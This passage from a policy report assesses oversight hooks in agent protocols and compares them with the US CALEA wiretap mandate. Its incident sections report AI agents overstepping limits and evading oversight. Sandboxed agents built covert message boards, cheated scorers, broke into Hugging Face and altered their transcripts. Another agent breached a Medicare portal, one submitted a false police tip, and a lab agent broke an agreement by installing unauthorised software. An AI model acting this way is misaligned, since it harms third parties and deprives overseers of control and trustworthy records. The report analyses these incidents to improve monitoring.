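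The routine record contains the agent's identity, the clause, the verdict, the time and the digest, but not the content. If the parties agree, the interlock can also keep an encrypted recording of the content, which people may open only on terms set in advance. Blycha and colleagues borrow this idea from aviation. Investigators may use a cockpit voice recording to find the cause of an accident, but any other use requires a competent authority to decide that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm.

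A law could turn this into escrow, in which an independent custodian holds the sealed data until an authority obtains it through legal process. The authority would have no permanent connection to anyone's agents, which avoids one of the main worries about wiretap-style access. But escrow can't stop a bad payment while it's happening, and the custodian has to guard the keys. In the interlock proposal, the companies decide whether to record and who may open the recording, so two companies with something to hide could choose not to record.

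Blycha and colleagues want governments to make registration a condition of taking part in the economy, much as companies must register before they trade. Any AI system that can introduce risk would be registered to a responsible person or company and subject to an interlock. Banks, airlines and other businesses would then refuse to deal with unregistered agents. This is closer to a mandatory hook than Chan's or Nugteren's ideas, but the hook wouldn't be in MCP or A2A. Agents would prove their authority through a separate protocol called AURA. Blycha and colleagues think the existing protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility or whether anyone validly granted the authority.

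Not much of this has been tried. AURA doesn't yet have a detailed message specification, and Blycha and colleagues list testing as future work. The experiments they cite tested something simpler, a layer of fixed rules around AI models that answer questions for government. In one, the layer improved all four models tested, across about 12,600 scored answers in two Australian states. But its developers recommended it only for single questions and answers, and excluded agents. There is also a commercial interest in AURA, since a company called Nooriam develops and maintains it, and Blycha and colleagues invite governments and businesses to discuss implementation in commercial confidence.

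The scheme would also have trouble with agents whose owners don't want to register. Someone could run a copy of an openly available model on their own machine without an interlock, and the system would detect the agent only when it tried to deal with a business that checked. Blycha and colleagues accept this and argue that it's a reason to require registration before too many unregistered agents are in use.

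Kevin Werbach's proposal relies more on incentives. Agents could register at three levels. The higher levels would offer legal protections to the companies that deploy them, and the top level would also require a bond, money that could be lost if things go wrong. The proposal doesn't require inspecting messages, but its remedies come after the damage has occurred.

### May a company read its agents' messages?

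In the United States, wiretap laws may restrict whether a company can monitor its agents. The federal Wiretap Act generally prohibits intercepting electronic communications, but makes an exception if one party consents. The hotel is a party to its own agent's messages, so its gateway is probably lawful under that rule. However, California and several other states require everyone's consent for at least some communications. If the hotel hires an outside company to run the gateway, it is also unclear whether that company acts for the hotel or counts as an eavesdropper.

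In the EU, data protection law applies whenever the messages contain personal data, such as the name of the manager who ordered the towels. The company then needs a legal basis for collecting the data and must not keep it longer than necessary. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. An agent's messages often mix personal data with other information. One conversation might contain a price list, a guest's medical request and an employee's complaint, and the gateway would usually store all three.

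The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research centre, argues that unclear privacy and wiretap law already deters companies from monitoring voluntarily. If so, lawmakers who want more oversight could start by stating clearly what companies may monitor. That would be cheaper than a mandate and wouldn't require redesigning protocols. A well-drafted duty to keep logs would also remove the legal uncertainty, so the argument doesn't rule out a mandate. It is strongest against a vague duty, which could expose a company to lawsuits whether it monitored or not.

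Liability law may also discourage monitoring. Blycha and colleagues report the legal scholar Noam Kolt's concern that a company's liability for its agent can depend on how much control it exercises, so the company might reduce its liability by controlling the agent less. Clearer permission to monitor wouldn't fix that, since a company that preferred not to know what its agent was doing could still choose not to monitor it. A duty to keep records would at least require every company to keep the same log, however careful it is.

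## What would a monitoring point have shown in recent agent incidents?

An oversight hook in MCP or A2A would probably have shown little of the best-documented agent incidents of 2026, because the agents acted mostly through command lines, ordinary websites and shared storage. The companies running the agents usually had a record of what happened, but often took weeks or months to read or act on it. Most of these incidents began in AI developers' own tests, some with safeguards switched off, so they are an imperfect guide to how a hotel's purchasing agent might fail.

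### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of flawed software and checks whether the agent can turn the flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access, and it meant to keep the agents apart from one another.

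The agents still found each other, through a message board they improvised inside a shared store from which they could install software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an outside evaluator that OpenAI let into its offices, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a way to cheat the automated scorer.

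OpenAI had several chances to notice. According to OpenAI, an agent left the first note of this kind on 12 May, and around 26 May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and the improvised board, and advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI took it offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had a new board, and from 11 to 13 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

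Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's staff did not realise that the intruder was probably theirs until 20 July, 23 days after the June alert, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files after another security alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

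A hook in A2A would have recorded none of the messages on the board. Neither would a hook in OpenAI's official tool for agent collaboration, because these agents weren't using it. An agent can leave messages in any shared place it can write to, and a rule about protocols wouldn't cover them. This behavior may not be rare or limited to one model. OpenAI found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels during training and that the training had reinforced the habit. METR adds that other companies' agents have set up similar boards.

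Monitoring the commands that the agents ran is more promising. Their tools included a command line, a browser and a package installer, none of which needs MCP. But if OpenAI's software had used an interceptor, which requires sending every command to a checking program first, the checker would have seen many dangerous commands. OpenAI later tried this on records of the incident, using a feature from its commercial coding product in which a second model reviews risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring, which covers the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

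These are a company's tests of its own products, run after it had learned what to look for. A bigger problem is that OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue. Paging someone earlier would have helped only if that person had stopped the agents. OpenAI seems to have drawn the same lesson. Under its new procedure, on-call teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm.

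### The Medicare portal

On 19 June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information.

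Almost eight weeks passed before OpenAI's security team documented the breach, on or before 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, which it did by emailing an inbox meant for security tips from the public. The email sat there for a day and a half. The agency confirmed the flaw on the fifth day after the email arrived, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach on the ninth.

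The agent came in through a public web interface, so Services Australia had no MCP server on which to put a hook. A hook on OpenAI's side could have recorded the agent's requests if its web tool had used MCP, but OpenAI already had a record, which is how the review found the breach. A second copy would have gone unread as well. The month-long delay between finding the breach and reporting it was unrelated to monitoring, and a legal deadline for reporting incidents would have done more to shorten it than any change to a protocol.

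### The false murder tip and an overlooked January intrusion

In a similar incident on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder, and Claude submitted the form as though it knew something. Police told the Associated Press that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, ten weeks later. The police heard about it on 7 October.

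Both sides had a record, but neither understood what its record showed. A spam filter was apparently the only check that worked that night.

The tip was one of several cases Anthropic disclosed that week. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data behind a restriction, and getting around the limits of one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

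Anthropic has since built something close to an oversight hook for its own tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built this without a legal requirement or a protocol change. But the classifier probably wouldn't have stopped the police tip, because Claude was supposed to be using live websites in that test. A rule that held every form for human approval would have stopped the tip, but it would also have held up a great many harmless searches and sign-ups.

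An intrusion in January took even longer to discover. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which included a fourth case, the January intrusion. Staff came across these transcripts in August, at least six months after the intrusion, while gathering material for METR.

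A network monitor could have caught the mistake on the first day from metadata alone, because a test meant to run without internet access shouldn't contact any outside address. The monitor wouldn't have needed to parse MCP or identify the traffic as coming from an AI agent.

### An agent in a university laboratory

The case closest to everyday use comes from a university research group that ran six agents for its daily work. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes how the main agent recommended installing a new software tool. An oversight agent objected that nobody had examined the security risks. The lead researcher agreed to wait, the oversight agent sent a message to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged it.

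Six hours later the researcher forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion. The agent argued for the tool again. The researcher said "continué", roughly "go on", and the agent took this as approval. Over the next few minutes it installed 107 unauthorised components, overwrote the list of its existing skills, and tried to run a command with administrator rights, which the system refused.

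The researcher noticed after twelve minutes and told the agent to stop. The oversight agent, which ran on a different company's model, found one of the unauthorised installations about 18 hours later during a routine review and removed it. It missed the 107 components and the damaged list, which a detailed forensic review found days after the incident.

A hook in MCP or A2A would have captured little, because the agents exchanged messages through shared files. Nothing monitored or restricted the main agent's command line. Even a complete record of the messages would have been misleading, because the last relevant entry was the main agent agreeing not to install the tool. A reviewer would have needed to compare the messages with the commands to see that the agent had broken that agreement.

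A validator that blocked the tool's installation in response to the refusal would have prevented the whole incident. Cuadros and Maiga recommend this kind of control, and the laboratory could have set one up on its own machine.

### How much would a protocol hook have covered?

The table separates what a hook in MCP or A2A could have shown from what other records showed. "Unread" includes cases where someone read a warning but didn't act on it.

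| Incident | Visible at a protocol hook? | Visible elsewhere? | Recorded but unread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: messages between agents | No | Package store, agents' transcripts | Partly. Staff found boards in May and June, and testing went on |
| Hugging Face: agents' commands | Only if OpenAI's software had sent them to one | Transcripts, security alerts | Yes. 23 days from the June alert to containment |
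| Medicare portal | Only if the agent's web tool had used MCP | OpenAI's logs | Yes, for almost 8 weeks |
| False police tip | Only if the agent's web tool had used MCP | Anthropic's logs, police tip records | Yes, for 10 weeks |
| Claude's January intrusion | Only if the agent's tools had used MCP | Anthropic's transcripts, probably network records | Yes, for at least 6 months |
| Laboratory: messages between agents | No | Shared files | No. The agents read them |
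| Laboratory: installations | No | Command history, the researcher's own conversation with the agent | Partly. Most of the damage went unnoticed for days |

No row has a plain yes in the second column. Four have an "only if", where the answer depends on how the operator had connected the agent to its tools. A law requiring MCP to contain a hook wouldn't change that, because an operator could still give its agent a command line or a browser that doesn't use MCP. A law requiring every tool call to pass through a checkpoint, whatever carried it, would have covered far more of the rows, but it would mainly regulate agents' software rather than the protocols.

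The last column is harder to reconcile with the view that the main problem is a lack of data. In every case, OpenAI and Anthropic had the relevant records of their own agents, and both employ people whose job is to find such incidents.

### Can anyone tell from the logs what went wrong?

Even when somebody reads a log, they may not be able to tell who or what caused a failure, as the 2025 experiment by Zhang and co-authors showed. METR's investigation is newer, used a much stronger model and examined a real incident, so it gives a better idea of what is now possible.

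Attribution to agents worked well. METR took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the action that produced it. It concluded that the agents in its set of about 1,300 transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Zhang and co-authors set a harder problem, finding the cause of a failure, which may not be the agent that wrote the message. But a company that wants to know whose agent sent an order may find it more useful to identify the sender.

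Understanding what the agents were doing, and why, was much harder. Most transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the investigators gave the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. The analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two datasets. When one transcript showed an agent using stolen credentials to propose a malicious change under an innocent-looking label, they left out how deceptive this was. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

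GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but isn't confident that it would have. It would be wise to have agents' logs reviewed by a different AI model from the one under review, though the laboratory did this and its reviewer still missed most of the damage.

The transcripts included rough start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate those and check its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Standard traces would have helped by giving investigators the times and order of events from the start.

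Many agents also experimented with altering their transcripts because they believed the scorer would read them. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found places where the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All of these alterations were small trials and easy to spot. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two accounts seem consistent only if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received.

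This is probably the best technical argument for a hook outside the agent, such as a gateway that keeps its own copy of each call. But that copy has to be stored where the agent can't reach it. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had administrator access to the systems that ran the package store. METR's copy of the message board dates from the following day, and METR couldn't rule out that agents had changed some entries.

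### The cost of reading everything

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing on about 1,300 transcripts, or around $300 per transcript, although the sum also paid for experiments. OpenAI provided the credits free and raised the investigators' usage limit tenfold so that they could get through the material, which is help that few victims of an agent's mistake could count on.

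Nobody could review all agent traffic this way, so companies check in stages. After the January case came to light, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, a little under 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

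Without the second stage, a person spending five minutes on each transcript would have needed about 400 working years to read all 9.2 million. Accuracy matters at least as much as speed. If Claude had wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000, people would have had to investigate 920 false alarms to find four real incidents. As far as OpenAI's account shows, the staff who let the ExploitGym run continue in June had only a few alerts to handle. A team that gets dozens of false alerts a week would presumably be quicker to dismiss the next one.

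OpenAI's review of tool calls also saves effort by checking only calls that need special permissions. A hotel could do something similar at its gateway. Simple rules would check every payment against the budget and the list of approved payees, a model would review unusual ones, and a manager would see perhaps one or two a day. The rules would take almost no computing power, and the gateway could skip most other calls after reading only their headers.

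Checking in stages works only if the first stage looks for the right thing. Signs of internet access are a good filter for tests that shouldn't have it. That filter would have been useless for the police tip, because every transcript from that test would have contained web addresses. Anthropic's July search missed some relevant transcripts before any reading began. A standard format would make it easier to search records from many systems together, but somebody would still have to know that the records existed.

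### Is partial coverage still worth having?

Supporters of hooks can fairly object that these incidents are the wrong test. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may deploy agents under agreed rules, or agents may operate on the open internet with nobody in charge. The incidents in the table come from the first and third settings. A hook in A2A would be most useful in the second, where companies have chosen a common protocol and each sees only its own side of a deal. Reid and colleagues warn that failures there can arise between agents, where no single organisation's controls reach.

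The objection is a good one for ordinary errors. If the hotel's agent pays €3,700 for a €370 order, neither agent is hiding anything, both use the protocol as intended, and comparing the two companies' records would quickly show where the extra zero came from. Mistakes like this rarely make the news, so a table of published incidents will undercount them. It will also omit undiscovered incidents, some of which better records might reveal.

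The case for attribution across organisations is weaker. A week after the attack ended, Hugging Face and OpenAI worked out that they were investigating the same intruder by comparing stolen credentials and finding an OpenAI server's name in Hugging Face's evidence. A verified identifier on every agent's messages might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner, but these agents were using other people's credentials and going through outside services, so they are very unlikely to have attached one. An identifier might have been more useful to the police in Philadelphia, because Claude wrote its tip as though it were a human witness. It could have shown them that the tip came from an AI agent, but Claude used a web form, so an identifier in MCP or A2A wouldn't have reached them.

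Partial coverage could do some harm if people mistook it for complete coverage. A supervisor who watched only an official channel during the Hugging Face attack would have seen nothing wrong. Whoever reads the log can manage this risk if they also know which tools the agent has and which of them bypass the hook. An operator can easily find this out about its own agents, but an outside authority that received only the protocol's traffic would have to ask for the information.

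## How does a telephone interception mandate work, and what does it yield?

US telephone companies have built monitoring points into their networks since the 1990s, and their experience is probably the closest thing to a trial of mandatory hooks. CALEA, the 1994 wiretap law, requires each carrier to be able to copy one customer's communications and hand the copy to the police when a court orders it. In 2025 judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps, and the authorities reported 5,633 arrests as a result. But investigators encountered encryption in about three out of ten wiretaps and usually couldn't break it.

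### Why Congress passed CALEA

US police tapped phones long before CALEA. A 1968 law let judges authorise wiretaps, and in 1970 Congress required telephone companies to help, after one had refused and won in court. No court had decided whether companies also had to design their networks so that taps would work. The question rarely came up while calls travelled over wires run by a single local company, because police could usually find a point on the line to listen in. That changed with the break-up of the Bell telephone monopoly and the spread of mobile phones and new calling features, according to the House Judiciary Committee's report on the CALEA bill, *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994).

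The FBI first told Congress of 91 cases in which technology had kept police from fully carrying out an authorised wiretap or call trace. When some people still doubted the problem existed, the FBI asked police forces again and reported 183 cases. In 54 of them, mobile networks lacked the capacity for the taps police wanted. In another 33, police couldn't capture the sound of a call and the digits a suspect dialled at the same time. The FBI supplied the details on condition that they stay secret, so outsiders couldn't check them. But Congress's auditors also found real difficulties, and the telephone industry's chief spokesman conceded that new services would probably make some taps impossible.

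In 1994, the police were ready to act on the data but couldn't get it, the reverse of the problem in the 2026 agent incidents.

Earlier versions of the bill that became CALEA would have covered every provider of electronic communications, which the committee took to mean every business and institution in the country. They would also have kept a service off the market if police couldn't tap it. Congress dropped both provisions.

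### What the law requires of carriers

Section 103 of the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (U.S. Congress, 1994) lists what a carrier must be able to do once the government has a court order or other lawful authorisation:

- isolate one subscriber's communications, leaving out everyone else's, and let the government intercept them as they happen;
- do the same for "call-identifying information", such as the numbers at each end of a call, if the carrier can reasonably get it;
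- deliver both in a form that the government can send to a place away from the carrier's premises;
- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting other people's privacy and keeping the tap secret.

The House Judiciary Committee wanted these duties to be "both a floor and a ceiling", so that police would get as much access as they had in the past and no more. The law gives police no power to dictate a design or forbid a new feature. A court can order a carrier to comply only if compliance is reasonably achievable and police have no other reasonable way to intercept the communications. A carrier can therefore launch a service even if it can't reasonably make that service tappable.

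Under section 105, a tap inside a carrier's switching premises can start only with lawful authorisation and the "affirmative intervention" of one of the carrier's officers or employees. Police therefore can't switch on a tap remotely, and someone outside the police handles every order and has a chance to notice a missing signature or a wrong number. Carriers must also file a security plan with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms.

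Regulators have disagreed about how far section 105 reaches beyond that. In January 2025, after Chinese hackers had broken into carriers' interception systems, the FCC ruled that the section requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception (Lide, *FCC Responds to Cybersecurity Threats with CALEA Ruling*). After a change of leadership, the FCC reversed the ruling in November by two votes to one (Nextgov, *FCC votes to reverse telecom security rulemaking issued under Biden*, 2025).

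Section 107 leaves the technical details to industry. A carrier counts as compliant if it follows a publicly available standard from an industry association or standards body, which lawyers call a safe harbour. It may also comply in another way, and the lack of a standard doesn't excuse it from complying. Anyone who finds a standard deficient, including a privacy group, can ask the FCC to write a better one. The committee thought that companies whose future depended on innovation should help decide how to meet the law's requirements. To show that Congress could delegate this much to private bodies, it cited a 1908 case in which the Supreme Court let the American Railway Association set the height of draw bars on freight cars.

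CALEA covers only telecommunications carriers. It exempts "information services", which in 1994 included email, internet access and online services such as America Online. It also exempts private networks, such as those that banks use for cash machines and transfers. Police can still wiretap all of these with a court order, and the owners must cooperate, but the owners don't have to design their systems for tapping. The FCC later brought broadband access and some internet telephone services under the law.

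MCP and A2A would probably fall under the exemption for information services too. The U.S. Congress defined an information service to include generating, storing, processing and retrieving information via telecommunications, which is roughly what a tool behind an MCP server does. The definition also covers software that lets computers controlled by the senders or recipients share data, which is close to what A2A does. The hotel's broadband provider has duties under CALEA, but the agents' messages it carries are encrypted.

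A carrier doesn't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. It is even allowed to offer encryption without keeping a key.

### One wiretap, from order to delivery

Detectives who want to listen to a suspect's mobile phone in a drugs case apply to a judge, whose order can last at most 30 days unless the judge extends it. They send the order to the carrier, now often through a secure portal, as Nextgov reports. The carrier must first check that the order is valid, according to an FCC guide for consumers. It can hire a specialist company to run the tap, but the carrier keeps the legal duty, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2006) pointed out.

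The technical work involves access, mediation and collection. The access function sits in the network, typically at the switch that serves the suspect's phone, and copies the suspect's communications. The mediation function puts the copies into a standard format and sends them to the right agency. The police run the collection function, which receives the formatted copies.

ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, uses a similar division in its July 2026 architecture for mobile networks and adds an administration function that controls the carrier's parts of the system. An authorised employee enters the suspect's number, the kind of information the order allows and the address of the police system. The administration function keeps the master record of the warrant and passes the number to the points in the network that might handle the suspect's calls. When the suspect phones someone,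 one point reports who called whom and when, and another copies the audio. Each sends its material to a separate mediation function, which forwards it to the police while the call goes on as usual. When the order expires, the carrier removes the number and the copying stops.

The handover from carrier to police has three channels, which ETSI's *Lawful Interception (LI); Handover interface for the lawful interception of telecommunications traffic* (2010) labels HI1, HI2 and HI3. HI1 is for administration and can be paper sent by post or fax. The police must use it to identify the target, give the start and end of the tap, say whether they want metadata alone or content as well, and cite their legal authorisation. They have no direct control over the carrier's equipment, and only the carrier can start, change or stop a tap.

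HI2 carries metadata. The carrier sends a record when a call begins, when something changes during it and when it ends, generally immediately. It doesn't have to collect call details its network wouldn't otherwise produce. HI3 carries content, as a plain copy of the conversation. If the network encrypted the call, national rules determine whether the carrier delivers it decrypted or supplies the keys. The carrier can't remove encryption the users added themselves.

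Each tap has a code that appears on all three channels, so that fewer people need to know the suspect's identity. If two agencies tap the same person, each gets its own code and the carrier keeps the taps separate. Another number links a call's metadata to its audio, much as a trace identifier links the steps of an AI agent's task. The 2026 architecture adds a fourth channel, HI4, through which the carrier can confirm to the police that it has set up the tap as expected.

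### What wiretaps yielded in 2025

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* counts 1,735 authorised wiretaps, 873 from federal judges and 862 from state judges. That is 24% fewer than in 2024 and 58% fewer than in 2015. The Drug Enforcement Administration had the largest fall in 2025, reporting 416 taps, down from 1,157 the year before, when it was clearing a backlog. Drugs were the most serious offence in 51% of applications. The taps ran for 47 days on average, and one in Massachusetts captured 315,815 messages in 98 days.

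The average tap cost $92,963, but only 804 reports included a figure, and one large case can distort the average. In 2023, a single drug investigation in Suffolk, New York, raised the average to about $1.7 million, according to U.S. Courts. The average for federal taps was steadier, at $105,754 in 2023 and $98,716 in 2025. These sums cover installing the tap and monitoring the communications, so they exclude what carriers spent making their networks tappable. Much of the money presumably pays for people to listen, and easier access would not remove that cost.

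By the end of 2025, that year's taps had led to 5,633 arrests, a little over three per order, and 503 convictions. One judicial circuit in Florida accounted for 869 of the arrests. The conviction count looks low partly because trials take time. Prosecutors also reported 1,217 convictions during 2025 from taps that had ended in earlier years. The two figures total about 1,700 convictions, or roughly one per order, though this mixes taps from different years.

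Encryption has changed telephone interception more than any other factor. The table combines the 2025 figures with those U.S. Courts published for 2024 and those The Washington Times (2016) reported for 2015.

| Year | Wiretap orders | Met encryption | Police couldn't decipher it | Share of orders that met encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 533 | 26% |
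| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 30% |

The true share for 2025 may be higher, because the courts had no prosecutor's report for 329 of the orders. A tap that encounters encryption may still yield ordinary calls and metadata. But the carrier can comply fully with CALEA and still deliver messages that police can't read, probably because a messaging app that the law doesn't cover often does the encrypting. A hook in MCP or A2A would similarly miss whatever agents sent by another route.

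### What the figures can't show

None of these numbers measures how many crimes wiretaps prevented. An arrest may stop a dealer's next sale, or a rival may make the sale instead, and the courts count neither. There is also no comparison group. Wiretaps are often part of large investigations in which police presumably have other evidence, so some of the 5,633 people might have been caught without a wiretap.

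CALEA's contribution is even harder to isolate. The courts don't record how many of the 2025 taps would have failed on a network not designed for tapping. The FBI's 183 cases are better evidence, but they are more than thirty years old and show only that the problem existed, not how well the law solved it.

The count is also incomplete. U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) excludes wiretaps under the main foreign intelligence law, interceptions to which one party consented and most orders for metadata alone. Prosecutors also don't all fill in the forms the same way. A 2021 Federal Judicial Center study, quoted by the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder, found that every county prosecutor could interpret what to report differently. The study's participants agreed that the reporting law was out of date.

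The reporting duty may be the part of the wiretap system most worth copying. The U.S. Code requires prosecutors to report the cost of their taps, the approximate number of people overheard, the resulting arrests, trials and convictions, and whether encryption blocked access to the content. Without a similar duty for agent hooks, lawmakers would find it hard to tell ten years later whether the hooks had been worth building.

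### How CALEA maps onto agent protocols

Most elements of CALEA have a rough counterpart among the monitoring tools for agents, but the match is often poor.

| CALEA element | Nearest counterpart for agents | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating one subscriber's communications (section 103) | A gateway or interceptor rule that selects one agent's messages | Carriers assign phone numbers, while an agent's program can give any name |
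| Call-identifying information (section 103) | Method and tool names, task numbers, trace identifiers | A tool's name can reveal much of the content |
| Delivery to police elsewhere (section 103) | Sending logs out through OpenTelemetry | MCP and A2A define no channel to an authority |
| Unobtrusive interception (section 103) | A transparent gateway | A required A2A extension appears on the agent's card |
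| Activation by the carrier's staff (section 105) | None | Interceptors run automatically, with no order to check |
| Safe harbour for industry standards (section 107) | European standards under the AI Act | MCP has not yet accepted an interceptor standard |
| Exemption for information services (sections 102 and 103) | The AI Act's lighter rules for most business agents | CALEA's exemption depends on the type of service, the AI Act's rules on how people use the system |
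| Limit on decryption (section 103) | A gateway that reads only traffic for which it has keys | An operator can usually arrange to read its own agents' traffic |

The carrier is the hardest part to replace. A phone company stands between the callers and normally has no stake in what they discuss. The hotel's agent connects directly to the supplier's agent, so whoever runs the hook will often be a party to the deal. If police suspected the hotel of fraud, ordering its staff to activate a tap would warn the suspect. The cloud company that hosts the agent would be more neutral, but police would have no such company to approach if the operator ran an openly available model on its own machines.

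Secrecy matters less for most of the proposed hooks, because the operator knows about them and usually installed them. This makes them much less intrusive than a wiretap, but also less useful against a dishonest operator. The hook may also be visible to the agent, and revealing the monitor's exact location could lead to tampering like the altered transcripts that METR found.

A wiretap also targets one person for a limited time, whereas a gateway typically records every agent all the time. The constant record can reveal problems that nobody suspected, such as the Medicare breach. A tap that began only after someone became suspicious would have missed that breach. But the constant record also collects a great deal of innocent business information, which a wiretap law would require police to leave alone.

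A judge has to approve a wiretap, though this check may be weaker than it sounds. Courts reported no refusals in 2015, according to The Washington Times, although prosecutors may bring only strong applications. An operator generally doesn't need a judge's approval to read its own agents' messages. But if a law gave a regulator live access to the hotel's gateway, the regulator would have something close to a permanent wiretap, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to require suspicion, a time limit and a judge's approval.

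## What did it take to comply with the telephone mandate?

Making US telephone networks tappable took much longer than Congress had planned. CALEA gave carriers until October 1998 to comply. In early 2006, the FBI estimated that only 10 to 20% of landline switches had the wiretap software running, although the government had spent about $450 million. Much of the delay came from a dispute over the technical standard. Carriers also often had the software but didn't turn it on, or didn't train anyone to use it.

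### The standard and the FBI's "punch list"

Congress let the telephone industry write the standard, which took three years. The FBI published its own requirements in June 1996. In December 1997, ten months before the deadline, an industry standards group published J-STD-025, which met many but not all of those requirements.

Two sets of critics then asked the FCC to change it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a privacy group, wanted to remove two features. One gave police the location of the antenna a suspect's mobile phone was using, and the other covered data sent in packets, as on the internet. The Justice Department and the FBI wanted to add nine features, which became known as the punch list. For example, police wanted to hear people on hold during a suspect's conference call, to know when somebody joined or left, and to get any digits the suspect dialled after a call had connected.

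By September 1998 carriers still couldn't buy equipment that met even the industry's own standard, so the FCC moved the deadline to 30 June 2000. The FCC's *Third Report and Order* (1999) kept both features that the privacy group opposed and added six of the nine that the FBI wanted. Five manufacturers expected to earn $916 million from the industry standard and $414 million from the punch list. A mobile industry association put the cost of the standard alone at more than $4 billion. The FBI thought even the manufacturers' figures were too high, because carriers could get discounts of up to 65%.

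Industry and privacy groups went to court together over four of the six additions and won. Tatel (2000) explained for the appeals court in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* that the FCC had never shown how signals such as busy tones fitted the legal definition of call-identifying information. The FCC also hadn't justified the expense. The punch list added more than 45% to the cost of complying, and the FCC called this "not so exorbitant" without saying what increase it would consider exorbitant.

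The digits a suspect dials after a call connects raised a harder problem. They may be another phone number entered through a calling-card service, which is metadata, or an account number entered at a bank, which is content. The carrier's equipment can't tell the two apart, and the FCC wanted carriers to be able to hand over both under the kind of order police need for phone numbers, which is much easier to get than a wiretap warrant. When asked how the FCC had protected privacy, its lawyer mentioned "a little bit of hand wringing and worrying". Tatel wrote that neither could "substitute for reasoned decision making".

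The court left the antenna locations and packet data in the standard, partly because the industry had put them there itself. In April 2002, about 20 months after the court's ruling, the FCC (2002) gave a fuller explanation and again required carriers to provide all the disputed features, with a deadline less than three months away.

A law about agents' metadata would face a worse version of the dialled-digits problem, because A2A's "metadata" field can hold anything, while a phone keypad has only twelve keys.

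### Where the $500 million went

Congress authorised $500 million to upgrade equipment that carriers had installed by the start of 1995. Carriers generally had to pay for newer equipment themselves. According to *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, about $103 million reached the fund in the 1997 budget year and the other $397 million in 2000 and 2001, after the original deadline had passed.

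The FBI spent about $450 million of this on software licences, which it bought in bulk from manufacturers such as Nortel, Lucent and Motorola. Carriers could then use the software free of charge. Buying in bulk was a sensible way to get a discount, but the auditors couldn't tell whether the price was reasonable, because the FBI had no adequate cost data.

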